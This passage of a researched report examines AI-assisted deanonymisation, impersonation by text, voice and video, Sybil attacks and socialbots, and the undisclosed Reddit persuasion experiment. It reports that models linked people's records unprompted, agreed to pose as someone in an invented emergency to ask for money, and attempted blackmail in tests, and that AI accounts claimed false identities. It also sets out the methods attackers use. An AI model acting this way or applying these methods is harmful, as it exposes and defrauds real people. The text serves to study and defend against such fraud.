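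A better test comes from 1,250 interviews about work and AI that Anthropic published in December 2025 with identifying details removed. The participants had reason to expect anonymity. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Lermen and colleagues believe they identified 9 of 33 correctly and 2 incorrectly, and Ko and colleagues confirmed six. In each case the researchers had to judge the matches themselves because the true names were not available.

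Scientists who describe their own published research are unusually easy to find. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Some of those matches could be wrong, and there is no way to count the people they missed.

To build a test with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum. They tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five each identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. The six strongest set-ups with web search were right on 89 to 97 percent of the answers they marked as high-confidence, so an attacker could discard the rest.

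With web search switched off, three models still named between 15 and 28 percent of the people, presumably because information about them was in the training data. All three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The same problem may affect the earlier results, because Hacker News and Reddit are probably in most training data too. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) similarly criticizes authorship studies as unreliable because they leave obvious clues in the text and don't keep test material separate from training data. Lermen and colleagues reply that their models did better when given more time to reason, which memory alone wouldn't explain. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on someone who isn't in the training data.

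### Where the method breaks

People who reveal little are hard to identify. In the film-forum test, at 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1 percent for those who had mentioned ten or more. Ko and colleagues chose 30 ChatGPT conversations because they contained private details, masked the names and addresses, and gave the conversations to an agent, which identified one person.

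To identify someone, the software also needs some public trace under that person's own name. In Wen and Li's tests, once the right name appeared in a search result, the models chose it 91 percent of the time. Most failures occurred because the name never appeared in the results.

Identifying someone gets gradually harder as the pool of candidates grows. On Hacker News, recall at 90 percent precision fell from 90 percent with 10 candidates to 55 percent with 89,000, or about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45 percent with a million candidates and 27 percent with 100 million, but nobody has tested pools that large.

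The attacker has a bigger problem if most targets have no match at all. Suppose a system correctly identifies half of the people who have a match, picks the wrong candidate for 1 percent of them, and wrongly names somebody for 1 percent of those without a match. If everyone has a match, its precision is 98 percent. If only one person in a hundred does, its precision drops to a third, because false matches for people without a match outnumber the correct identifications.

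Lermen and colleagues report that when only one account in 10,000 has a match, their system still finds at least 9 percent of the matchable users at 90 percent precision. I would not put much weight on this number, because it allows only about one false match per million accounts, and they tested just 5,000 accounts that had no match. A system that wrongly named one in 5,000 could easily have passed that test without an error, and its real precision would then be about 4 percent. They note that their estimates become unstable when matches are rare.

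Deliberately false details can make a person harder to identify, but they don't always work. Wen and Li took 143 of the synthetic interviews whose subject at least one model had identified and replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, changing less than 1 percent of the text. The models' average success rate fell from 75 to 34 percent, and no model could identify the subject in 44 of the interviews. But several models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, attributed this to transcription errors, and still named the right person.

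### What defences achieve

People usually anonymise text with a program that finds and masks names, places and dates. On the same 143 interviews, this lowered attackers' average success only from 75 to 62 percent, and at least one model still succeeded on 85 percent of them. Masking misses much of the identifying information because it is in ordinary phrases, such as a description of somebody's role on a particular project. Wen and Li trained a small model to mark the passages that had helped attackers, and removing those passages lowered average success to 35 percent.

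Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the whole text. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews that an agent had already matched to a person or a small group. Their own system, AURA, uses a web-searching model to find details that could identify the speaker, then replaces only the passages containing them. They also measured how much useful information a researcher could still recover.

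| Defence | Interviews identified out of 53, across three attacking models | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar details | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting against a model that guesses attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
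| Random word replacement at its strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

More identifying detail survived as the model's instructions specified more carefully what to preserve. AURA offers the best compromise in the table, but it loses about a quarter of the useful information and is not guaranteed to withstand a stronger attacker. Changing only the style of a text protects identity less, and *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* reports that such changes were ineffective against matching by embeddings.

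Model makers could also tell their models not to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, such an instruction cut the average success rate to 22 percent. Two set-ups no longer identified anyone correctly, but one still did in 58 percent of cases. In 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it.

Ko and colleagues asked models to do ordinary analysis on two small tables with one person in common. Claude 4.5 linked that person's records in 77 percent of cases, although nobody had asked it to identify anyone. A privacy instruction reduced this to 7 percent and lowered the model's score on the analysis only from 0.97 to 0.92. When the user asked it to find a named person's record, the same instruction cut its task score from 0.99 to 0.45. The instruction is more useful for preventing accidental identification than for stopping attackers, because an attacker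 who runs his own model will leave it out.

Lermen and colleagues recommend that websites limit how many profiles anyone can download by setting rate limits, detecting automated scraping and restricting bulk exports, but they did not measure the effect of any of these. Such limits would probably help somewhat, because an attacker who can collect only a random tenth of a site's accounts will have the right one only a tenth of the time. They would not protect someone whose account the attacker has already singled out, since an agent needs only that person's posts and a search engine. Lermen and colleagues also doubt that AI companies can catch the misuse, because summarising posts and ranking profiles look like ordinary work.

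### What an attacker does with a name

An attacker who knows someone's name can connect what they have said in private to their employer, colleagues and family, and use it to build a pretext. Someone who complained on a forum about a late supplier might get an email at work about that delivery. Lermen and colleagues expect such profiles to support personalised scams on a large scale, and software can already write the messages. They also describe a slower approach, in which a hostile group identifies important employees and befriends them online before asking for anything.

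The same information helps with impersonation. A public career history shows who the target's manager is, and old posts may show how friends write to each other. The intruder in Maria's mailbox had to break in to learn whom to imitate, but much of this information may be available without a break-in.

An attacker who can link a name to an account needs nothing more to threaten its owner with exposure. In 2006, the internet company AOL released search histories without names. Ko and colleagues selected 40 that contained repeated references to places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web access worked out who had made the searches in 10 cases that the researchers could confirm. Once a criminal knows who searched for help with an illness, a debt or a family crisis, they can demand money to keep it secret. AI models have also attempted blackmail themselves in tests.

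The software might target the wrong person. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes had the correct name in their search results but gave a different answer. In 82 percent of those cases, the answer was another specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

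## Posing as someone the victim knows

The first programs to exploit friendships found the user's friends in a list already stored on the infected machine. In December 1987, a student at the Clausthal University of Technology in West Germany wrote a program that drew a Christmas tree in text characters. It then read the user's file of correspondents' addresses and mailed a copy of itself to each of them. The copies paralysed several international networks, including IBM's.

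The program could spread only if recipients ran it. People might have been wary of a program from a stranger, but this one came from a colleague's real account, and the colleague did not know he had sent it.

Melissa, which appeared in March 1999, added a pretext. It hid in a Word document and mailed itself to the first 50 entries in the victim's address book. The subject line described the email as an important message from the account's owner, and the text described the attachment as the document the recipient had asked for. Colleagues often ask each other for documents, so many recipients could easily believe they had asked for this one. In May 2000, ILOVEYOU mailed itself to every address in the book with an attachment presented as a love letter. Because it came from someone they knew, such as a colleague, recipients were less likely to dismiss it as junk mail. The attachment's file extension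 showed that it was a program, but Windows hid the extension by default.

These worms sent everyone the same text, so anyone who received several copies could guess that something was wrong. Emotet began in 2014 as a program that stole banking details, and its operators later used it to copy whole emails from infected machines. By 2019 they were using these emails to reply to real conversations. The recipient saw a short answer with a link or an attachment, and his own earlier message quoted underneath. Emotet usually sent these replies through unrelated stolen accounts, so they showed the correspondent's name but came from a different address. That would have given Ben a clue that he didn't get from Maria's hijacked account, though a reader who sees his own words in a message has little reason to check the address.

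### How much a friend's name adds

In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) measured how a familiar sender affected students at Indiana University. They collected data on friendships from social network sites, using software that anyone with a little scripting experience could have written. They sent each target an email that appeared to come from a friend, while a control group got the same email from an invented person with a university address. Both emails linked to a site clearly outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university password. The researchers counted a success only when the university's login service confirmed the password.

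In the experiment, 349 of 487 students (72 percent) gave up their passwords to someone using a friend's name, compared with 15 of 94 (16 percent) when the name was a stranger's. Because this control group was small, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 23 percent. Even at 23 percent, using a friend's name roughly tripled the rate.

The attack used very little information about the friendship. The researchers forged the sender's name without breaking into any account, though many students later insisted that their email had been hacked. Among science students, 77 of the 96 who received a message that appeared to come from a friend fell for it, compared with none of the 17 in the control group, whose message came from a stranger. After each successful login, the site showed an overload message asking the student to try again later. Some students came back and entered their passwords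 more than 80 times.

In one version of the experiment, a coding error caused 260 students to receive a forwarded message that they had supposedly written themselves, and 53 percent still gave up their passwords.

The targets were 18 to 24 years old and had disclosed a lot about themselves online, and mail systems now reject many forged senders, so I wouldn't expect a 72 percent success rate today. The gap in success between messages that appear to come from a friend and those from a stranger is more likely to have lasted, because a message sent from a friend's hijacked account passes any check for forged senders.

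### Imitating how someone writes

Jagatic and colleagues made no attempt to write like each student's friends. Language models could do this for every message, and most experiments judge the results with software from forensic linguistics. An authorship verification program compares two texts and decides whether the same person wrote both. Some programs turn each text into an embedding, as in the deanonymisation experiments, but train it to place texts by the same writer close together whatever their subject. The distance between two embeddings *a* and *b* is

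*d* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is zero when they point in the same direction. An imitation succeeds if its distance from the target's real writing falls below a threshold chosen to separate pairs by one author from pairs by two.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 Amazon reviewers and asked every model to write a new review in each person's style. Each model made 400 attempts. Real reviews by the same author were on average 0.20 apart, reviews by different authors were 0.37 apart, and the threshold was 0.26.

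| Model | Average distance from the target's reviews | Imitations below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.30 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.49 | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.44–0.48 | 0% |

Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. Its simple-prompt reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the samples, while the reviewers' own two sets of reviews had 58 in common. A more detailed prompt told the models not to copy, but Gemini still produced 690 matches. In one case it took a reviewer's complaint about Fitbit and replaced the company's name with "the developers". Copying is poor evidence that a model can learn a style, but it might still be useful to a fraudster, because an employee may find an email more convincing if it is full of the boss's real phrases.

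Gupta and Ishihara also chose the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144. Consistency was the best predictor of successful imitation, so the average person's writing is probably harder to imitate.

Some results look much better for the models. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 400 people who wrote news stories, emails, forum posts or blogs. The models got five samples of each person's writing and a summary of what to write. Verification software accepted about 96 percent of the imitated emails as the target's work. However, it also accepted about 85 percent when the models had seen only the summary, so it was evidently responding to subject matter as well as style. It accepted only 17 to 21 percent of the imitated blog posts, which are written more informally, even when the models had samples. Using ten samples instead of two made little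 difference.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, had GPT-4o rewrite one source text from each collection of emails, text messages or tweets in the style of many different people, which kept the subject constant. They tested four kinds of prompt against six verification methods, and the imitations failed verification. Some methods rejected them more reliably than they rejected genuine writing by the wrong person, partly because the model used a more varied vocabulary than people do. GPT-4o is an old model, but the newer models in Gupta and Ishihara's test mostly failed too.

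In all these attacks, someone simply asks a chatbot for an imitation. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 experiment in which more strategic attacks using open-source models fooled verification software up to 78 percent of the time.

### Fooling someone who knows the writer

Ben doesn't have verification software, and a friend or relative may miss what a linguist would catch. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later saw that he put them in grammatically different places than she did.

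*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez et al., 2025) tested models on the people best placed to catch an impostor. The researchers recruited 114 friends, relatives and other acquaintances of 12 people. Each participant chatted by text for three minutes with either the person they knew or a model posing as that person, then decided which it had been. The models had access to memories extracted from the person's old messages, and the researchers timed the replies to match that person's typing speed.

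Among models given only a prompt and a sample of chat, a version of Claude 3.5 did best, passing in 25 percent of conversations. GPT-4o passed in 5 percent. Both tended to be too enthusiastic. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a much smaller model, passed in 44 percent after further training on the target's message history, which cost less than five dollars. With only 500 training examples, it about matched the best prompted model. The small model sometimes changed the subject abruptly, perhaps because real friends often text about things that have just happened around them.

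The real person passed only 71 percent of the time. Participants knew that some of their partners would be machines, which made them suspicious of their own friends. Someone who gets an ordinary message without that warning may be easier to fool. On the other hand, a request for money may raise more suspicion than a brief chat about pizza toppings. Every model that Shi and colleagues tested would pose as someone in an invented emergency and ask for money.

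Getting a large private message history is harder than training a model on it. A person who takes over an email or messaging account gets both the history and the identifier that contacts recognize, so they may not need a very good imitation.

### From a short recording to a voice

Most voice cloning systems do roughly the following:

1. A neural network converts a recording of the target into a speaker embedding. It has learned from many speakers which features distinguish one voice from another, such as pitch, timbre and accent, and it tries to ignore the words.
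2. A second network takes this embedding and a new text, and predicts how the sound should change from moment to moment if that speaker were reading it.
3. A third turns the prediction into an audio signal.

Some systems merge these steps or work directly from the sample. Voice conversion starts with someone else's speech instead of text. It keeps the words and timing but changes the voice to the copied one, so an impostor can hold a conversation in it.

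The recording can be short because the system has already learned how people talk in general and needs only enough audio to distinguish this speaker from others. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand Than Human Voices* (2026) puts the minimum at a few seconds. It also reports that clones are easier to understand than human speech in noisy places. Researchers do not yet know why, but this could help a fraudster on a bad phone line.

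Cloning a voice is also cheap. In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's voice that told them not to vote in the primary. A magician had made the recording for $150, using a voice-cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month.

### What listeners can tell

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports separate tests of whether listeners can tell whose voice they are hearing and whether they can tell that a voice is artificial, using clones of 220 speakers. In the first test, people heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. The typical listener judged a clone and its original to be the same person in 83 percent of pairs, compared with 100 percent for two real clips of one speaker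 and 11 percent for two different people with similar voices. In the second test, listeners knew that some voices were artificial and had to pick them out.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran a similar human-or-AI test with 40 real voices and their clones. They then repeated it with new listeners and added 40 artificial voices that were not clones of any real person. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used 16 clips in the style of telephone scams, half of them recorded by people.

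| Human-or-AI test | Listeners | Synthetic voices taken for human | Real voices taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with the invented voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| *Can You Tell It's AI?* | 22 | 6 of 8 clips, by majority | 3 of 8 clips, by majority |

Accuracy can mislead here, because someone who calls every voice human gets all the real ones right. Researchers therefore often use *d′*, which converts the rates of correct and false identifications to units of the normal distribution, then subtracts the false rate from the correct one. A listener who can't tell the difference scores zero. Lavan and colleagues' listeners averaged 0.10 in the first test and 0.13 in the second. The scam clips also gave a result close to zero, though 22 people and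 16 clips are too few to say much about scams in general. Barrington and colleagues' averages give a *d′* of about 0.7, so their listeners had some ability to spot clones.

The recordings may explain the gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the real and the artificial voices, which took away some signs of a human speaker. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. A real call is longer than one sentence and at least partly unscripted, which should help the listener, but few people expect a cloned voice when they answer the phone.

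Listeners did somewhat better in earlier studies. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites accuracies of 72 percent for synthetic political speeches and 73 percent in a study of more than 1,200 people. Barrington and colleagues point out that several earlier experiments did not use the best commercial cloning systems of their time.

Suspicion also affects how people hear real voices. Lavan and colleagues' listeners judged the same recordings of real people to be human 81 percent of the time when the only artificial voices were the unconvincing invented ones, but 62 percent of the time when the artificial voices were clones.

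### Listeners who know the speaker

Everyone in those experiments was listening to strangers. A parent who has heard a child's voice for years should notice more. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of themselves and a friend, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. Strangers tended to rate the clones as more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the voice rated the clones lower or about the same, possibly because synthesis smooths out a speaker's accent and habits, which may appeal to strangers but not to friends. Participants rated their impressions and did not try to detect clones, so the results do not show how many would have noticed a fake.

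*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closer to a real fraud. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, it cloned one person's voice and simulated a scam call to the other from that person's number. The calls were highly persuasive, and the participants thought the scheme would work especially well in a family emergency. The experiment had 14 participants and no strangers' voices for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the voice from that of the number. In practice the two reinforce each other, because a familiar name on the screen leads the listener to expect a familiar voice.

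A family emergency also discourages careful listening. A son who has supposedly just been in a car crash has a reason to sound strange, call from somewhere noisy and hang up quickly.

### Replacing a face on a call

Live face replacement applies a similar idea to video. Software tracks the operator's head position, gaze and expression in each frame. A neural network then uses pictures of the target to generate the target's face with the same pose and expression, and the software blends it into the frame.

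Reviewing earlier research, Barrington and colleagues report that people do no better than chance at distinguishing real from AI-generated head shots. For video, people barely beat chance in some studies but were right at least 80 percent of the time in a large study of fabricated political speeches. The speakers in that study were famous, and viewers could examine a finished clip. On a work call, a colleague may appear in a small, blurry window, but the viewer can ask him questions.

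The best-known video fraud did not require the impostors to answer questions. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. It mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. The employee was then invited to a video conference with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million, to five bank accounts.

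According to Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The fraudsters had apparently prepared the images from existing video and added synthetic voices. They asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, with hardly any real conversation. Like Vinge's Mailman, they avoided exchanges that might have exposed them. The deception came out only when the employee checked with head office.

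The video call worked because the employee treated it as a check on the suspicious message. It was not an out-of-band check, because the fraudsters were behind both the call and the message. The number of people on screen probably helped too, since an employee who doubts one face may be reassured when several colleagues seem to accept it.

### What the loss figures count

We can't tell how common such frauds are from Arup's loss, though it is well documented, or from the FBI's figures for 2025. The $3 billion lost to business email compromise includes frauds like the one against Ben, which needed no synthetic voice or face, and the $893 million in AI-related losses includes cases that didn't involve cloned voices or faces.

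The AI-related losses were about 5% of the more than $17 billion lost to cyber fraud that year, and averaged roughly $40,000 per complaint. One fraud the size of Arup's would equal the losses from more than 600 average complaints, so a few large cases could noticeably change the annual total.

### Automatic detectors

Software might detect cloned voices that people miss. The speaker recognition systems that many organisations already have check only whether a voice resembles a known person's, and a clone is built to pass that check. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* warns that the systems used by forensic laboratories are much less accurate on cloned voices. It therefore recommends checking first whether a recording is artificial, but describes reliable detection as a largely unresolved problem.

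Software that detects cloned voices is trained on examples, so it may learn to recognize small flaws left by particular cloning programs, which other programs may not leave. Telephone compression can also hide these flaws or add new ones to real speech. A high score on recordings from familiar programs is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on clones made by newer ones.

Text detectors can perform unevenly. Gupta and Ishihara successfully trained software to distinguish human reviews from those written by six models, but they had labelled examples from all six. Wang and colleagues used GPTZero, a commercial detector, without training it on their material. It almost never classified human writing as AI-generated, but it classified 17 percent of GPT-4o's imitation emails and 54 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's as human. Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector may have been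 tuned to GPT models.

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when cloned voices are rare. Deanonymisation has the same problem when most accounts have no match. Suppose a phone company screens 100,000 calls, ten of which use cloned voices, with a detector that catches 95 percent of clones and wrongly flags 1 percent of real callers. On average, it will catch 9.5 clones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 0.94 percent of its alerts will be correct.

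Even if the detector caught every clone, only 0.99 percent of its alerts would be right. For half of them to be right, it would have to flag no more than about one real caller in 10,500. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study flagged 61 percent of clones and 33 percent of real voices. If people did the same on ordinary calls, only about one suspicion in 5,400 would be correct.

Barrington and colleagues note that most detection methods examine a recording after the call, but a victim needs the warning during it. Monitoring every call to provide that warning would create a privacy problem.

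A company could get much better results by screening only calls that ask for new bank details. If one such call in 20 is fraudulent and uses a clone, the same detector's alerts will be right 83 percent of the time. This assumes the detector recognises the cloning program. If it detects only 60 percent of clones from an unfamiliar program, the other 40 percent will pass without an alert. The company would still need to call back on a number it already has, even when there is no alert.

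## Inventing people who do not exist

Calling back on a known number does not help against an invented person, and one deceiver can invent many people. In her Usenet study, Donath reported the claim that people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Douceur used that line as the epigraph to *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and proved a stronger claim about computer networks. He showed that, without a trusted authority to vouch for the other parties, a computer that can observe them only through their messages has no practical way to make sure that two of them are different.

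Fake identities are a threat wherever a system's safety relies on having many independent participants. A storage network may keep copies of a file on five strangers' machines so that no single stranger can destroy it, and a forum may give weight to a view that many members endorse. Neither precaution works if one party controls all the machines or all the member accounts.

### Why a network cannot count its members

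Douceur's model makes assumptions that favor the defender. Every participant can send a message to all the others, every message arrives within a fixed time, and nobody can break standard encryption. Honest participants present one identity each, while dishonest ones present as many as they can. An identity might be a cryptographic key that only its holder can use. Such keys prevent impersonation, but they don't stop one participant from presenting many identities, since anyone can generate a thousand keys.

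Without a trusted agency, a participant can either test newcomers itself or rely on members it has already accepted. A useful test has to be something that one party cannot do twice, such as a computing puzzle. The challenger sends a random number *y*, and the newcomer must find values *x* and *z* such that

hash(*x* | *y* | *z*) ends in *n* zero bits

A hash function scrambles its input unpredictably, so the only way to find an answer is trial and error. The work doubles with each extra zero bit, but checking an answer always takes a single calculation.

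Participants have unequal computers, so an attacker with *ρ* times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as *ρ* participants. If an old phone must be able to solve the puzzle in a minute, an attacker who rents machines equal to 10,000 such phones gets 10,000 identities. A harder puzzle doesn't help, because it slows the attacker and the phone by the same factor, and the phone's owner drops out.

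The challenger must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one machine to solve the puzzle for any number of identities in turn. A storage test avoids this problem, because the challenger can give each identity a large block of random data to keep and repeatedly ask for excerpts. But the test works only if the block fills most of a participant's disk, which leaves honest members little room for anything else.

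Relying on existing members to vouch for new ones is no better. If the network admits anyone whom *q* members vouch for, an attacker with *q* identities can use them to vouch for as many more as he likes. Even an attacker with one weak computer can gain extra identities if members run their tests at different times, because he can show a different identity to each group of *q*. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, he can get 100 identities this way. A network designed to survive when a third of its identities are hostile would then be safe only if fewer than about one party in 300 were hostile.

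Douceur concludes that tests could work only if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested everyone at once, and each identity needed more participants to vouch for it than there were hostile parties. He thinks no large network can meet these conditions. Tests can still make each identity more expensive to create, which may deter a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per account but won't deter someone who needs only five accounts and has a lot to gain from them.

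A trusted issuer could solve the problem by giving each person one certificate. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but adds that Douceur gave no way to ensure that nobody gets two. In practice, somebody has to check this manually or in person, and the issuer must also find and cancel lost or stolen certificates. Personhood credentials, which prove that the holder is a real person without revealing which one, are meant to provide the benefit of an issuer while preserving anonymity.

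### Friendship as evidence

Some defences are meant to work without an issuer, by examining who is friends with whom. An attacker can create a million accounts and make them all friends with one another, but a friendship with a real person requires that person's consent. If few real people consent, few friendships will link the fake accounts to the real ones.

A program can look for the boundary between real and fake accounts by taking random walks. It starts at a trusted account, moves to a random friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. Suppose there are a million real accounts with 100 friends each, which gives 100 million links to follow from the real side. If 1,000 of these lead to fake accounts, each step has about a one-in-100,000 chance of crossing the boundary, and a 20-step walk has about a 0.02 percent chance. The program can then treat accounts that its walks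 rarely reach as suspect.

Adding more fake accounts doesn't help the attacker in this calculation, because only the accounts' friendships with real people count. The defence therefore depends entirely on real people turning down strangers. If 100,000 fake accounts had 30 real friends each, every step of a walk would have a 3 percent chance of crossing into the fake part of the network, and nearly half the walks would reach it. Making the program stricter would hurt real communities that keep to themselves, because they too have few links to the rest of the network.

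In *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues tested how readily real people befriend invented ones. For eight weeks they ran 102 "socialbots", programs that each controlled a false Facebook profile. The bots had attractive photographs and posted random quotations. They first sent friend requests to people picked at random, then to the friends of those who had accepted.

| Recipients | Requests | Accepted | Rate |
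|---|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 5,053 | 976 | 19.3% |
| Friends of people who had accepted | 3,517 | 1,921 | 54.6% |

The acceptance rate rose with the number of friends a person shared with a bot, to about 80 percent among those who shared the most. Boshmaf and colleagues report 3,055 acceptances in total, 158 more than the sum of the two phases, but either figure gives roughly 30 real friends per bot.

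Mutual friends probably explain only part of the jump from 19 to 55 percent. People with many friends were more likely to accept a stranger, and they are also more likely to appear on somebody's friend list, so the second group was probably more sociable to begin with. This makes no difference to the defence, because each acceptance still made the next one easier to get. In these wider circles, 331 people even sent friend requests to the bots.

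Facebook blocked only 20 of the 102 profiles, apparently because users had reported them as spam. In a pilot, it had blocked 93 percent of 15 profiles, which had neither posted updates nor started out with friends. Among the people who accepted the bots, the share of email addresses visible to the bots rose from 2.4 percent before the experiment to 71.8 percent afterwards, and the share of birth dates rose from 3.5 to 72.4 percent. An invented friend can therefore collect material for a pretext or for deanonymisation.

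These figures are old and come from one site. The bots of 2011 also had an obvious weakness, because they posted random quotations and could not answer questions about them.

### False life histories on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested accounts without that weakness between November 2024 and March 2025. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds, even partly, award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

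The researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that a program discarded posts that required recent knowledge and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account published the winner. A researcher read every comment before it was published. In the personalised condition, a model also guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments.

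| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised to the poster | 18% | 13–25% |
| Based only on the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Written by a model trained on earlier winning comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The personalised comments did better than 98 percent of the forum's most successful members. Comments based only on the post did almost as well, so profiling the posters seems to have added very little.

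The accounts also used invented personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, Reddit let them release the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the contents of all 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts. The writer claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 42.9 percent of the comments, appealed to personal experience in 64.7 percent, and cited formal training or expertise in only 3.9 percent. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

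The experiment can't establish that the false biographies made the comments persuasive, because nobody assigned some comments to claim an identity and others not to. The comments may have been persuasive simply because their arguments were good. Jaidka and Ahmed found authority claims of some kind in nearly all the AI comments, whereas earlier studies of the same forum found none in most human counter-arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare AI and human comments from the same threads.

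The reported effect may also be exaggerated because the researchers dropped posts that were later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 the accounts had commented on. If the three groups were about equal in size, the accounts earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts would have produced no more, the rate over all 1,061 would be 6.6 percent, still more than twice the human figure, so the deletions probably did not create the advantage. Replying fast may have helped too, though the researchers say their results held up when they allowed for timing.

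Forum members also objected that some of the posters might themselves have been bots, which the researchers could not rule out. However, human commenters were arguing with the same mixture of posters, so bots would distort the comparison only if they preferred arguments written by other bots. A delta is also a weak measure of belief, because awarding one takes little effort and nobody asked the posters a month later whether they still held the new view.

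The researchers reported that no user had ever raised a concern that AI was writing the comments. This is evidence that the accounts blended in, but someone who suspects a bot may scroll past without saying so.

Most of the anger was about ethics. The moderators said the accounts had broken the forum's ban on AI-generated comments and Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University thought the damage went beyond the people deceived, because a debating forum depends on members believing they are talking to one another.

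The researchers replied that they could not have done the study if they had disclosed the AI, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university at first took a similar view, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, though it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. But its ethics committee had given non-binding advice beforehand that participants "should be informed as much as possible" and that the researchers should follow the platform's rules, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers later apologised more fully, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

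Only some of this research requires deception. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants gave informed consent, and a program then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed something neutral. That comparison is cleaner than the one on Reddit, but it can't measure how people respond when they don't know they are being studied, which was the Zurich team's reason for leaving the laboratory. Still, the moderators had helped with other studies and said they were happy to do so when researchers asked first. The harm check is also hard to take seriously as a defence, since a researcher read and approved comments from an invented rape victim.

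### Employees under false names

A false employee has to keep up the deception through an interview, a background check and months of work, while a Reddit persona only has to be convincing for one exchange. In May 2022, the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned in a joint advisory that North Korea had sent thousands of IT workers abroad, many of whom got remote jobs by posing as people from other countries. Some earned more than $300,000 a year, and much of the money went to the North Korean government.

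These identities usually combine invented and stolen details. The name and Social Security number may belong to a real American, while the career, the references and the face on the video call belong to someone else or are made up. A background check on the stolen name comes back clean because the real person has a clean record.

The US Justice Department described one such operation in July 2025, when a court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison. The overseas workers she helped had used 68 stolen identities to defraud 309 American businesses, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's house, believing their new employee lived there. She kept the laptops running so that the workers could use them from abroad, and investigators seized more than 90.

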